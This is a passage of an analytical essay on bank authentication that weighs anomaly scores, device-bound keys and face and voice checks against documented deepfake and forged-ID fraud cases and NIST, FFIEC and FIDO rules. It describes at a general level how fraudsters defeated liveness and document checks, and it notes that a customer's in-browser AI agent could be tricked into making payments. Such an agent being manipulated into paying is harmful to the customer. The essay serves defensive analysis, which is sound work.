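A growing share of sessions may have no person at the keyboard, as customers can let a software agent log in, fill in forms and pay bills for them. An agent that runs on a company's servers has a strange network address, an unfamiliar browser and machine-like typing, so a good anomaly detector should flag it even though the customer has authorised it.

Published tests provide little evidence of how often this happens. Lotto and colleagues note that their data didn't cover every accessibility tool, or sessions that mix human and injected input, so they can't estimate false alarms for people who dictate or use software to type. A bank could exempt known agents, but that would give thieves good reason to pose as one.

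The opposite error is harder to detect. An agent that runs inside the customer's own browser has the customer's device, address and cookies. If someone tricks it into making a payment, the login looks normal and only the payment might stand out.

### The case for a silent trigger

These scores are too inaccurate to let anyone in or shut anyone out, but they can be used to decide whom to ask for further proof. The customer sees nothing unless the score is high, and then only has to confirm the login. At the Telenor setting that caught 68 of the 87 takeovers, a typical regular customer would face a request at every sixth login. If that rate held for all 12.5 million logins, the service would send about two million requests, or roughly 31,000 for each takeover it caught. That would be unacceptable if each request were a locked account, but it is tolerable when the customer only has to tap a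 phone, and many services ask far more often.

Wiefling and colleagues report that only 2.5% of Twitter users and about 4% of Facebook users had turned on two-factor authentication around 2021. For everyone else, the realistic alternative to a password with a risk score was a password alone.

A bank, by contrast, can require a second proof from every customer. If it skips that proof whenever the score is low, a thief who has bought a customer's profile may need only the stolen password. Campobasso and Allodi note that a stolen profile often covers several accounts, including email, so the thief may also be able to read a code sent by email.

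The type of check the bank uses therefore matters as much as its timing. Lin, Ilia and colleagues (2022), in *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, cite research in which checks tied to the customer's device blocked more than 94% of phishing-based hijacking attempts and all automated ones. If the score flags 78% of takeovers and the device check stops 94% of those, the bank stops about 73% of all takeovers. Using the device check at every login would stop about 94%, but it would inconvenience every customer each time.

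## Are the alternatives any safer?

A bank that stops trusting voices, faces or behaviour has to trust something else. OpenAI, EPIC and the ACLU assume that the replacements are better, and iProov denies it. The best-known fraud cases don't help settle this, because the criminals never faced a biometric check.

### Frauds that deceived people

Early in 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Despite some early suspicions, the employee sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024). The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that does not name the firm, gives the police account. Police believe the fraudsters made the meeting in advance from public video and audio of the finance chief. Nobody on the call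 responded to the employee, and the payment instructions came later by message.

Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, lost money in a similar way in February 2026. Its chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a deal abroad. A caller then spoke in the voice of a lawyer the chairman knew personally, and emails supplied the account details, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). The chairman asked the finance director to send about €95 million. Roughly €53 million was recovered and €36 million is missing, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, so the claim that the caller used a cloned voice rests on unnamed sources and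 an Italian newspaper's account of the investigation.

US prosecutors accuse three people of using AI to impersonate executives and defrauding companies of nearly $130 million, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026).

These cases are weak evidence about automated checks because no matcher scored the lawyer's voice and no liveness check examined the finance chief's face. The payments came from people with the authority to make them. Arup told CNN that the fraudsters compromised none of its internal systems, as reported in WebJosh's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*. Device-bound keys would not have helped, since the deceived employees would have used them to approve the transfers. The cases also can't show how often such frauds succeed, because nobody counts the employees who became suspicious and hung up.

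The Fideuram fraud counts against letting a person judge whether a voice or face is real, because the chairman knew the lawyer's voice and still accepted the fake. Phoning the supposed sender back on a number already on file would have been a better test than listening closely.

### Frauds that got past a machine

The most detailed case of criminals passing an automated check comes from Hong Kong. In April 2025, police arrested eight people accused of using at least 21 lost identity cards to apply for 44 bank accounts. Thirty of the applications passed the banks' online checks, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025).

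In half of those 30, the fraudsters had used AI to blend their own face with the cardholder's, and in the other half they had replaced the photo on the card with their own. The selfie then matched the card, as in the fraud that FaceTec described. The document check failed, and document checks were also the weakest part in the US government's tests. Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told the South China Morning Post that banks have no identity photos of their own to compare with, so a fake card and a fake name can pass if they match each other.

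Police broke up another group in October 2025. It had passed banks' face checks with altered cards, opened 19 accounts and obtained about HK$220,000 in loans and credit, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ13*. The two cases may overlap, since the group operated from September 2024 to April 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*.

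An earlier Hong Kong group used a face-swap program when lenders asked for a face check. The group opened 54 accounts with stolen cards, but only four of up to 90 loan applications succeeded, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*. Lenders refuse applications for many reasons, so the loan figures don't show how often the face swap worked.

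The Dutch finance minister told parliament in May 2024 that a face-recognition fraud then in the news had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024). By March 2026, a Dutch court was hearing that a man had opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names, using doctored images of his own face (Dutch News, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026).

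The largest number comes from Brazil, where a gang got into about 3,000 accounts linked to Gov.br, the government's login service, by defeating face and liveness checks with deepfakes, simulated videos and realistic masks, according to Souza Júnior (2025) in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*. This is the clearest report of liveness checks failing against criminals, but it is a newspaper opinion piece and doesn't say how many accounts were breached by each method. In a separate Brazilian case, O Popular reports that police suspect a group of trying to defeat the face check on 259 accounts at a digital bank, though not necessarily of succeeding.

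Some frauds have succeeded without AI. A New Jersey man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, which used ID.me to verify claimants, and the state approved dozens of them. The loss was at least $3.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*. The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* (2022) reports that, according to prosecutors, he wore a curly wig to verify fake driving licences. ID.me's investigators spotted him and referred the case to the authorities.

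In other cases no check fails, and even a perfect face check would pass the person because they are who they claim to be. China Construction Bank's *Combat Financial Crimes* warns of fraudsters who persuade victims to take the selfie and liveness test themselves, then borrow in their names. The Standard's *HK sees 30pc surge in money laundering cases* reports that most people arrested in Hong Kong's money-laundering cases were ordinary citizens who had handed over their own accounts.

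None of these cases involves a criminal getting past a bank's speaker check. The best public evidence from outside laboratories that these checks can be fooled still comes from a handful of reporters who tested their own banks.

### Why the record is thin

The two Hong Kong cases of 2025 produced at most HK$1.1 million in loans and card spending. The city's police recorded HK$8 billion in fraud losses in a single year (The Standard, *HKAB launches Anti-Fraud Education Campaign*), about 7,000 times as much. On this evidence, fooling face checks accounts for a small part of fraud, although the true share is certainly higher than recorded.

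Part of the reason is a lack of data. Hong Kong police, for example, keep no breakdown of how fraudsters misuse identities. They also don't count blackmail cases that involve AI, because they regard AI as a tool rather than a category of crime, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*.

Banks have their own reasons not to publicize successful attacks. Doing so would show other criminals which bank to try, worry customers and perhaps help victims sue. A bank may also not know that it was fooled, since a successful impostor looks like any other customer until a loan goes unpaid. Most public cases are ones in which the police caught somebody, so they overrepresent careless criminals. In Spain, a man accused of impersonating 30 people on video checks was discovered when his face-changing software briefly failed and showed his real face, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after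 face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026).

### How the alternatives fail

There is better data on the alternatives, because large online services can count the attacks they stop. The most useful study, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts and is the source of the 94% figure for device checks. Some of the rates in the table come from Google's summary of the same research.

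| Check | Main way it fails | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | the thief has stolen, bought or guessed it | no protection once stolen |
| Questions about the user | the thief knows or can guess the answer | stopped as few as 10% of phishing attempts |
| Code by text message | the victim passes it on, or the thief takes over the phone number | stopped 96% of bulk phishing, 76% of targeted attacks |
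| Staff on the phone | the caller sounds plausible and knows the right facts | researchers could get around the checks at all five US phone carriers they tried |
| Staff in person | the clerk misjudges a face, or the customer works for the fraudsters | passport officers accepted the wrong person's photo in 14% of trials |
| Device-bound key | the thief has the device and its PIN, or gets the bank to register a new one | no user who relied only on security keys fell to targeted phishing |

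Attackers can often guess the answers to security questions, and users often forget them. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2015) found that an attacker with one guess would get an English speaker's favourite food right 19.7% of the time, and that 40% of English-speaking users in the US couldn't recall their answers when they needed them.

Even a mediocre voice check may be better than security questions. The matcher that Hong and colleagues tested stopped between 17% and 57% of clones, even though the attacker had 20 minutes of clean speech to copy. Lloyds' claim that voice is safer is plausible, and a bank that replaces voice checks with security questions has probably gained nothing.

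Receiving a code by text message proves only that somebody controls the phone number. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) opened prepaid accounts with five US carriers, then phoned the carriers and asked them to move the numbers to new SIM cards. All five used checks that an attacker could pass or avoid. The study is also the best available measurement of how well phone staff verify callers, whom they usually can't recognise and so have to question. Google's figures for text messages probably overstate the protection they give today, because they predate the spread of phishing sites that pass on a stolen code within seconds.

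Criminals get past in-person checks more by recruiting people than by defeating technology. Prosecutors say that a crew in the Bronx recruited homeless people and took them into bank branches to open accounts for a $10 million cheque fraud. According to *How a $10M check-fraud ring in Bronx exploited the homeless* (Pape, 2026), the controls the crew beat were mostly human. If the recruits used their own names, even a clerk who judged faces perfectly would have let them through. The passport trial showed that clerks make mistakes, and good face matchers make far fewer errors than clerks on people of similar age, sex and race, though the two tests used different photos. The main strength of a branch is that a thief has to appear in person for each account, in front of witnesses and cameras.

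Device-bound keys do best because the browser includes the website's address in what the key signs, so a signature made on a fake site won't work on the real one. The customer also has no code to read out and nothing to remember. But a key doesn't stop someone from approving an unwise payment, as the Arup case shows, and malware on the device may still be able to act after the customer has logged in.

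### Losing the phone

All of this applies only to a customer who still has the device. Someone who has lost their phone needs another way into their account, and a thief can try to use it by pretending to be them.

Suppose a bank's device-bound key fails against one thief in 10,000, and the bank restores access after a remote selfie check. The best passive liveness system in the 2025 US tests accepted 1.7% of the fakes that worked best against it. A thief who has everything else the recovery process requires will skip the login and claim to have lost the phone, which works 170 times as often. With the system that accepted about 14%, it works 1,400 times as often. So a bank can replace every face and voice check at login and still depend on a face check for account recovery.

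Deepfaked faces can also defeat authentication by text message. OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026) reports that police broke up a group that used them to pass phone companies' checks, take over victims' lines and reach their financial accounts. The summary is AI-generated and gives no success rate, so it is only preliminary evidence. If it is right, the victims' banks were relying on another company's face check.

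The same weakness exists when a service first issues a strong credential. The man arrested in Spain allegedly made 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates, which let the holder log in to services and sign documents with legal effect. SC Media does not report how many attempts succeeded. Any certificate issued this way would have been cryptographically sound but held by the wrong person.

Recovery does have the advantage of being rare. Suppose 20,000 of a bank's million customers need recovery in a year, and thieves make 100 of the requests. A detector that catches 90% of fraud and flags 1% of honest requests would raise 90 real alarms and 199 false ones, so about 31% of its alarms would be real, compared with under 1% for ordinary sessions. The bank can also wait a day or two, alert every device and address it has on file, and cap payments until the wait is over. A customer who registered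 a second key in advance avoids the procedure.

Hong Kong regulators plan to start testing a different check for remote account opening in 2026. The government's identity app, iAM Smart, can use a phone to read the chip in an identity card and compare the data with immigration records. The chip check should stop the altered cards used in the local cases, because a new photo on the front doesn't change the official record. The face check would still have to reject a thief with a stolen but genuine card. The app is also voluntary, so banks can use the chip check only for customers who have registered.

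### Who gets locked out

Removing biometrics can also lock out honest users. Device-bound keys need a recent phone, a computer or a separate token. In Google's experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone to hand when the service asked for it, and 34% couldn't recall their second email address. Most of these people would get in later, but someone who shares a phone or can't afford one that supports keys would not.

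A rural customer may lose a day's work visiting a branch, and a person who can't leave home can't visit one at all. For some disabled customers, a biometric check is the easiest option. A blind customer may find it simpler to speak a phrase than to copy a code from a screen, and someone with limited use of their hands may prefer a face scan to typing. For others, a tremor, a speech impairment or a facial difference can make the biometric check fail.

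Wrongful rejection by biometric systems is better measured. The median remote identity check in the US government's volunteer study rejected about 15% of genuine applicants, and selfie checks reject more people in poor light. A rejected customer can try again and may lose only a minute. But rejections are concentrated among particular people and phones, so some customers will fail every time, which leaves them in much the same position as people without a suitable phone.

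Nobody appears to have measured both kinds of exclusion in the same population. A bank could do so fairly cheaply by offering a sample of customers both routes and recording who still had no access a week later. Until then, it is safest to assume that the two groups overlap only partly, so offering either route alone shuts out people the other would serve.

### Which comparison favours which view

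For a customer who already has a registered device, removing the voice check is safer. A device-bound key resists phishing far better than a remote voice or face check resists copying, and improvements in voice generators don't weaken it. OpenAI's advice is sound for these customers, provided the bank doesn't bring the voice check back for account recovery.

The vendors and Lloyds have the better argument if the alternative is a password, security questions or a call-centre employee's impression of the caller. A strong face check would probably stop more thieves than any of these, and a speaker check with a good fake-voice detector might too.

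Opening an account is harder to secure because a new customer has no registered key and the bank has no earlier record of them. The real cases are concentrated here, and in many of them the fraudster got past the document check rather than the face check. Neither better liveness checks alone nor a ban on biometrics that left the bank relying on a photo of a card would have stopped many of them. Adding proof from the document's issuer, as Hong Kong plans, addresses this failure and keeps the face check to catch thieves with genuine cards. This supports NIST's approach of combining proofs, with a branch or a live member of staff for people who can't verify their identity remotely.

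## When should a learned score not decide access?

A score decides access when the system admits or rejects someone based on the score alone. Standards bodies and bank supervisors have ruled this out in some situations, and the evidence on fakes and injected video supports ruling it out in a few more.

### What official bodies require

NIST writes its login rules for US federal agencies, though companies can choose to follow them. The rules ban voice comparison and require a physical authenticator alongside any biometric. They also require presentation attack detection (PAD) for faces and recommend it for fingerprints and irises. The service must offer every user a way to log in without biometrics.

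NIST also limits failed attempts. A biometric system may allow at most five consecutive failures, or ten if it has presentation attack detection (PAD) that meets the requirements. It must then wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with PAD, it must disable biometric authentication.

These limits work well against strangers but much less well against a good fake. At the highest false match rate (FMR) that NIST allows, 1 in 10,000, a stranger who used all 100 tries would get in about 1% of the time. A fake that passes 7% of the time would almost certainly succeed within 100 independent tries, and the 90 delayed tries take only 45 minutes. The physical authenticator therefore has to stop most attackers who have a good fake.

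A separate volume of the guidelines covers opening an account, since a new customer has no authenticator yet. For this step, NIST requires the matcher to reject no more than 1% of genuine users, while the login rules only recommend a rate below 5%. The 7% limit on successful impostor attacks becomes mandatory for remote checks. Independent testers must examine the algorithms periodically, the service must publish the results, and no demographic group's error rates may be more than 25% higher than the overall rates.

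To counter injected video, the same volume requires services to look for signs of a virtual camera, a simulated phone or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. They must also check the images for forgery, test that check against available fakes and record how many it misses. NIST recommends attestation but doesn't require it. It concedes that every kind of remote identity check is vulnerable and that these measures can't stop every attack.

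Banks follow different guidance, FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, which US bank supervisors issued jointly in 2021. It calls a single proof of identity inadequate for high-risk transactions, even when the bank has other layers of security. A transaction's risk depends partly on the amount and whether the payment can be reversed. But the guidance also lists "biometric voice recognition" among the stronger checks a call centre might use before resetting a customer's login.

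New York's bank supervisor took nearly the opposite position on voice in October 2024. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) reports that the supervisor encouraged banks to use digital certificates or security keys instead of text-message codes and checks that deepfakes can beat, such as voice and video. A New York bank can therefore find official support both for and against using voice checks at its call centre. The newer advice is the better guide because the older document predates the spread of cheap voice cloning.

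Supervisors also have general guidance for the models that banks use. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports that the version issued in April 2026 is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. Speaker matchers and anomaly detectors are neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance presumably covers them at those banks.

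In its specification TS 119 461, the European standards body ETSI sets requirements for companies that check identities for trust services such as electronic signatures. These companies need an independent test of their injection defences, whereas NIST is less specific about who has to test such defences.

### What a certificate leaves untested

A buyer who can't run these tests may rely on a certificate. The FIDO Alliance has one programme for the biometric part of phones and tokens and another for selfie checks, each with several levels:

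| Certificate | Volunteers for the matching test | Limit on strangers accepted | Limit on fakes accepted, for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or token, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 15% |
| Phone or token, Level 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 15% |
| Phone or token, Level 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% |
| Phone or token, Level 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 7% |
| Selfie check, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7%, and 4% over all types |
| Selfie check, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7%, and 4% over all types |

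Another passage in the same document gives Level 1+ a limit of 1% and Level 2 a limit of 0.01%. The table is almost certainly the correct version, because 25 volunteers can't establish a rate of 0.01%. If none of n independent comparisons produces a false match, the true rate is, with 80% confidence, below

−ln(0.2) / n ≈ 1.6 / n

Comparing 25 people with one another gives 300 pairs and an upper limit of about 0.5%. With 100 people there are 4,950 pairs and a limit of 0.033%, which is the figure for the higher selfie level. The 245 people at the higher phone and token levels give 29,890 pairs and a limit of about 0.005%, below the required 0.01%. For the levels with only 25 volunteers, the vendor must support a claim of 1 in 10,000 with its own data, which the laboratory reviews.

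A certificate is good evidence that a particular version of a product, at a threshold the vendor chose, stopped most fakes of 14 types, six of them simple and eight harder to make. The programme tests each type with 15 people. Since 2023 the types have included deepfake video, but only video shown to the camera. The programme does not test injected video or the most elaborate class of fakes. A separate programme covers whether the identity document is genuine.

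The laboratory also switches off the limit on attempts, so the published rate is for a single transaction. A certified selfie check may allow five tries. If 7% of one type of fake passed and the tries were independent, at least one of the five would succeed about 30% of the time.

Testing for differences between groups of people is optional. A vendor that chooses to do it must show that the system rejects fewer than 6% of genuine users in each age, gender and skin tone group.

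Some of the gaps may narrow. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned the latest NIST guidelines, including their new injection rules, into items an assessor can check. But an assessor can confirm that a service has injection controls without measuring how many attacks they stop. The same caution applies to iProov (2025), which lists injection detection among the ways its product meets the guidelines.

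### Seven conditions

Whether a score should decide alone depends partly on the cost of adding another proof. Suppose a share a of logins are attacks, the score lets through a share q of them, and each success costs L that nobody can recover. If the second proof stops nearly all the remaining attackers and costs c per login, it pays for itself when

L > c / (a × q)

As an example with invented figures, if one login in 10,000 is an attack, 7% of attacks succeed, and a second proof costs five cents per login, the second proof is worthwhile when a successful attack would cause a loss above roughly $7,100. If 60% of attacks succeed, as with a good voice clone against an unaided matcher, that threshold drops to about $830.

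A bank can't simply plug in numbers, because it rarely knows *q*, and *a* will rise once criminals learn that a check is weak. All but one of the conditions below cover cases where the loss is large or the success rate is high or unknown. The other concerns honest users.

| Condition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The harm is large or hard to reverse | bank supervisors' guidance |
| The attacker controls the capture device | partly NIST, partly the evidence on injection |
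| The target's voice or face is public | inferred from the evidence |
| There is no independent second proof | NIST |
| Attempts are unlimited | NIST for each account; inferred for many accounts |
| No independent test has used current fakes | NIST for regular tests; inferred for current fakes |
| Wrongly rejected people have no other route | NIST |

A learned score should not decide access when a mistake could cause large or irreversible harm. Retraining a detector protects the next customer, but it doesn't recover money already lost. Deciding what counts as large is difficult, since an $800 loss may be trivial for a bank and disastrous for the account holder. Banks can make a transfer easier to reverse by delaying it. A payment that is held for two days and triggers an alert to the customer requires less certainty at login than an instant one.

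When an attacker may control the device, the server can't be sure that the video or sound came from a real camera or microphone. For logins where the server does the comparison, NIST requires the server to authenticate the sensor or device first. Almost every selfie check uses a device the service doesn't control, so a strict ban on such checks would end remote account opening. Services therefore have good reason to keep using them, but should not let one check decide access alone.

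Politicians and finance chiefs are the easiest people to copy, but a short recording is enough to clone a voice, and most people have a photo online. It is therefore sensible for a bank to assume that any customer's face or voice can be copied, and to take extra care with customers who are both well known and able to approve large payments.

A learned score should not decide access when the service requires no independent second proof, because an attacker with a fake then has nothing else to beat. Requiring a second proof can shut out people without a suitable phone, so the service has to offer an alternative, such as a separate token or a visit to a branch.

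A learned score should not decide access when attempts are unlimited, because each try gives an attacker another chance. Explaining rejections also helps the attacker improve. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* generally allows no more than 100 failures in a row for one authenticator on one account, which gives someone guessing a six-digit code a 1 in 10,000 chance. Such limits can lock out honest customers, however, and they don't stop someone who tries many accounts once each.

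A learned score should not decide access if the detector hasn't been independently tested on current fakes. Detectors often do much worse on generators they haven't seen, so an old test result may greatly overstate current accuracy. NIST requires periodic independent testing for account opening but doesn't define how recent the fakes must be. A test that includes at least two generators newer than the product's last update gives some idea of how the product handles unfamiliar ones, though vendors can fairly object that any test is out of date within weeks.

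If honest people have no other way to get access, that is a reason not to let a score refuse them, even when the system is very accurate. A matcher that wrongly rejects 1% of a million applicants turns away 10,000 of them. NIST requires services that check identities to have a complaints process that applicants can easily find. Thieves can also use an alternative route, so it should be slower than the normal one but no easier to fool.

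### When one phone supplies every score

A bank whose app collects many signals may still not have the required second proof, because one compromise can defeat every signal that depends on the same phone. For example, the app might score the customer's face, how they hold the phone, their location and how usual the device is, and the bank might then text a code to that same phone.

Suppose three checks each let through 5% of attackers. If they fail independently, an attacker beats all three 0.0125% of the time. Now suppose that a share g of attackers control the phone completely and can fake whatever it sends:

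chance of success = g + (1 − g) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

If g is only 1%, the chance is about 1.01%, about 80 times higher. A fourth check on the same phone, also with a 5% failure rate, would barely change it. A separate token that only one attacker in 1,000 has stolen would cut it to about 0.001%.

Adding up scores can hide the fact that one attack may fake several signals. Many systems multiply the odds that the customer is genuine by some factor for each signal. Four signals that are each ten times as likely from the customer as from a thief would raise those odds 10,000-fold, which is correct only if the signals are independent. If one piece of malware can produce all four, the odds may really rise little more than tenfold. A sum also lets a high score on one check make up for a failure on another. Rantahalvari and colleagues avoid this by never letting a good motion score override a rejection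 by the face matcher.

Malware on the customer's own phone is harder to spot than a thief's phone, because the location and device history are genuine. A text-message code arrives on the same phone. NIST accepts a second channel that ends on the same device as the first, provided the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation, and malware that can read both breaks that condition.

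Proofs can depend on one another even without malware. Households often share a phone, and NIST advises public services not to stop several people from registering the same one. Possession of that phone then can't distinguish members of the household, although a PIN or face check might. A key also stops being a separate proof if a customer can replace it by passing the face check it was supposed to back up.

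When a phone or token combines several biometrics, or adds a PIN or location, the FIDO Alliance has laboratories test the combined decision instead of multiplying the rates for each check. This captures fakes that fool two checks at once, but its programme has no test with a compromised phone.

Most people do their banking on the phone that receives their codes, and requiring a second device at every login would lock many of them out of their accounts. A key in the phone's protected hardware is much better than a code sent by text message, because malware can't easily copy the key to another device. A second device matters most for large payments and changes to the account's security settings.

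### Five cases

The table shows what each view implies in five common situations. Some of the answers are inferences, since nobody has published a position on all five.

| Should a score decide? | Remove remote biometrics | Trust tested products | Combine proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking one's own phone | yes, because the data stays on the phone | yes, but this doesn't tell a bank who the person is | yes, but logging in to an account needs a separate check |
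| Large transfer by voice over the telephone | no | a strong product can add useful evidence | no; NIST excludes voice entirely, and some banks use it as one layer |
| Opening a bank account by selfie | no; offer staff or a digital ID | yes, if the product has good independent results | yes, as one of several routes and with document checks |
| Resetting an employee's login through a help desk | no; use a backup key or meet in person | a face check with PAD can do it | only alongside other proof |
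| Watching a session for unusual behaviour | not without a right of appeal | yes | yes, to ask for more proof |

#### Unlocking one's own phone

Few of the conditions apply to unlocking a phone by face or fingerprint. The attacker needs the phone, the phone limits attempts, and the owner can use a passcode if the scan fails. EPIC and the ACLU prefer checks on the person's own device to remote ones, so this use is compatible with all three views.

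FaceTec argues that an unlocked phone shows anyone else only that the person is enrolled on that phone. NIST partly addresses this by requiring users to present their face, finger or PIN again when they use the phone's key to log in, even if they have just unlocked the phone. If the phone uses its front camera for this, the user must also do something deliberate, such as tap a button, because the camera could capture their face while they are doing something else.

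An independent measurement of how often masks and photos unlock current phones could change minds. Apple does not publish this rate. If it were well above 7%, people who favour on-device checks would have to recommend a PIN for high-value keys. A very low rate would strengthen the case for unlocking by face, though it would not show that face unlock is safe when the owner is asleep or under threat.

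#### A large transfer by voice

This case meets nearly every condition. The payment may be irreversible, the caller controls the telephone, and recordings of the customer may be public. A bank that relied on the voice score alone would also have no second proof. Altman called this use crazy, and bank supervisors' guidance rejects a single proof for high-risk transactions. Even some banks that use voice matching, such as Wells Fargo, agree that a match alone shouldn't be enough.

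The remaining dispute is whether to collect the score at all. ValidSoft would keep it, and a good detector could catch some callers whom staff would believe. But a bank gains little from also scoring the voice if it already asks the customer to confirm the payee and amount in its app, using a device-bound key. For companies, the controls FFIEC lists include approval by a second employee, which doesn't depend on recognising anyone's voice.

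The test of real bank lines proposed earlier would help settle whether voice is worth keeping as an extra layer. A good result would weaken OpenAI's case for removing voice altogether, but it wouldn't justify releasing a large payment on the score alone. Even one successful attack in 15 tries is too many when a single transfer can empty an account.

#### Opening an account by selfie

When someone applies for a bank account remotely, they control the camera, their face may be public, and the bank has no registered key to check. EPIC opposes repeated remote face checks, while ID.me's chief executive, quoted by iProov, calls biometric verification one of the most secure and inclusive methods. In a public comment on NIST's draft, Turbeville argues that counterfeit documents can be indistinguishable from real ones, so the only effective way to stop large-scale fraud is to combine a selfie check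 with a search for the same face on other accounts.

The duplicate search would help detect a criminal who puts their own photo on many victims' cards, since the selfie always shows the same face. It finds less if the criminal spreads the applications over many banks that don't share data. NIST allows such searches to wrongly flag up to one person in 1,000, which could mean 1,000 honest people in a million applicants. NIST therefore requires a person to review a match before the service refuses anyone.

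Under NIST's limits, the document check is the weakest part. It may accept 10% of forged documents, compared with under 7% of impostor attacks for the face check and one stranger in 10,000 for the matcher. A criminal with a live face and a forged card therefore mainly has to pass the document check. The service must compare the details on the card with official or other reliable records, but a forger who copies a victim's real details will pass. The service also sends a notice to a validated address or phone number, which gives the victim a chance to object, though perhaps only after the account is open.

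The evidence best supports using a selfie check as one input to the decision, with proof from the document's issuer where possible. At the level of checking where selfie checks are usually used, NIST recommends offering more than one route, including a code mailed to a confirmed address or a comparison by trained staff. Even EPIC and the vendors could accept this approach if applicants had a real choice.

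Staff are not an easy fallback, however. iProov fairly argues that human examiners have biases they don't notice, while testers can measure bias in software. But testers can measure human mistakes too, and NIST requires annual assessments of staff who compare faces. NIST also tells staff to make unpredictable requests on video calls, such as asking the caller to move an object in front of their face. In the Brno experiment, covering part of the face made one tool's face swaps harder for software to detect, so services should test which requests help their staff before relying on them.

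The most useful test would be to give the same fakes, including injected video, to leading products and trained staff. If the products stopped far more fakes than the staff did, without rejecting more honest people, EPIC would have less reason to prefer live staff. If both often failed on injected video, the vendors would have to accept a stronger link to the document's issuer, such as reading the document's chip.

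#### Resetting an employee's login

Someone who calls a help desk about a lost phone can't use the normal second factor, so thieves make the same call. The harm may be large, because an administrator's login can open a whole company's systems. FFIEC warns that attackers have often tricked help-desk staff into resetting passwords. The checks it suggests include calling back a known number, secure video chat and voice recognition.

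NIST offers safer ways to recover an account protected by two proofs. The user can supply two recovery codes obtained by different methods, supply one code and log in with a method that still works, or repeat the original identity check. The service must then notify the user, so that the real employee finds out about a reset they didn't request. The service may let a help-desk agent handle recovery only if a documented risk analysis supports it.

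A face check alone should not be enough to give a caller access to an administrator's account, because the caller controls the camera and senior staff often have their pictures online. A vendor could argue that a tested face check is still better than an agent's impression of a voice. That argument is stronger for employers than for banks, because an employer already has a photo of the employee, so there is no document to forge.

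People holding any of the three views could accept a simple arrangement. The employee registers a spare key in advance, and if that is also lost, a manager who knows them confirms the request in person or by calling a number already on file. A face check could be added for remote workers. An employer can measure how well this works by having testers request resets for consenting staff, using cloned voices, injected video and ordinary persuasion. If a face check stopped many more testers than the manager's call did, opponents of remote biometrics should accept it as part of the process.

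#### Watching a session

An anomaly score is most useful when it only triggers a request for more proof. NIST makes monitoring optional and requires services to include it in their privacy assessments. FFIEC goes further and lists behavioural biometrics among methods for authenticating customers. The published error rates don't support that use, because typing checks still accept strangers far more often than NIST allows for other biometrics.

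The three views nearly agree if a false alarm only makes the customer tap a phone. They differ more if the bank freezes the account, because most alarms concern honest people, and EPIC and the ACLU want those people to have a right of appeal. A large payment should still need its usual confirmation when the session looks normal, because a thief may have bought the customer's browser profile.

Banks could supply the missing evidence by publishing, from their own records, how many confirmed takeovers the score caught, including those that used stolen profiles, and how often it wrongly flagged disabled customers compared with others. Low false-alarm rates that were similar for both groups would answer much of the civil-liberties objection. If the score missed most thieves with stolen profiles, banks that skip other checks after a low score would have to stop skipping them.
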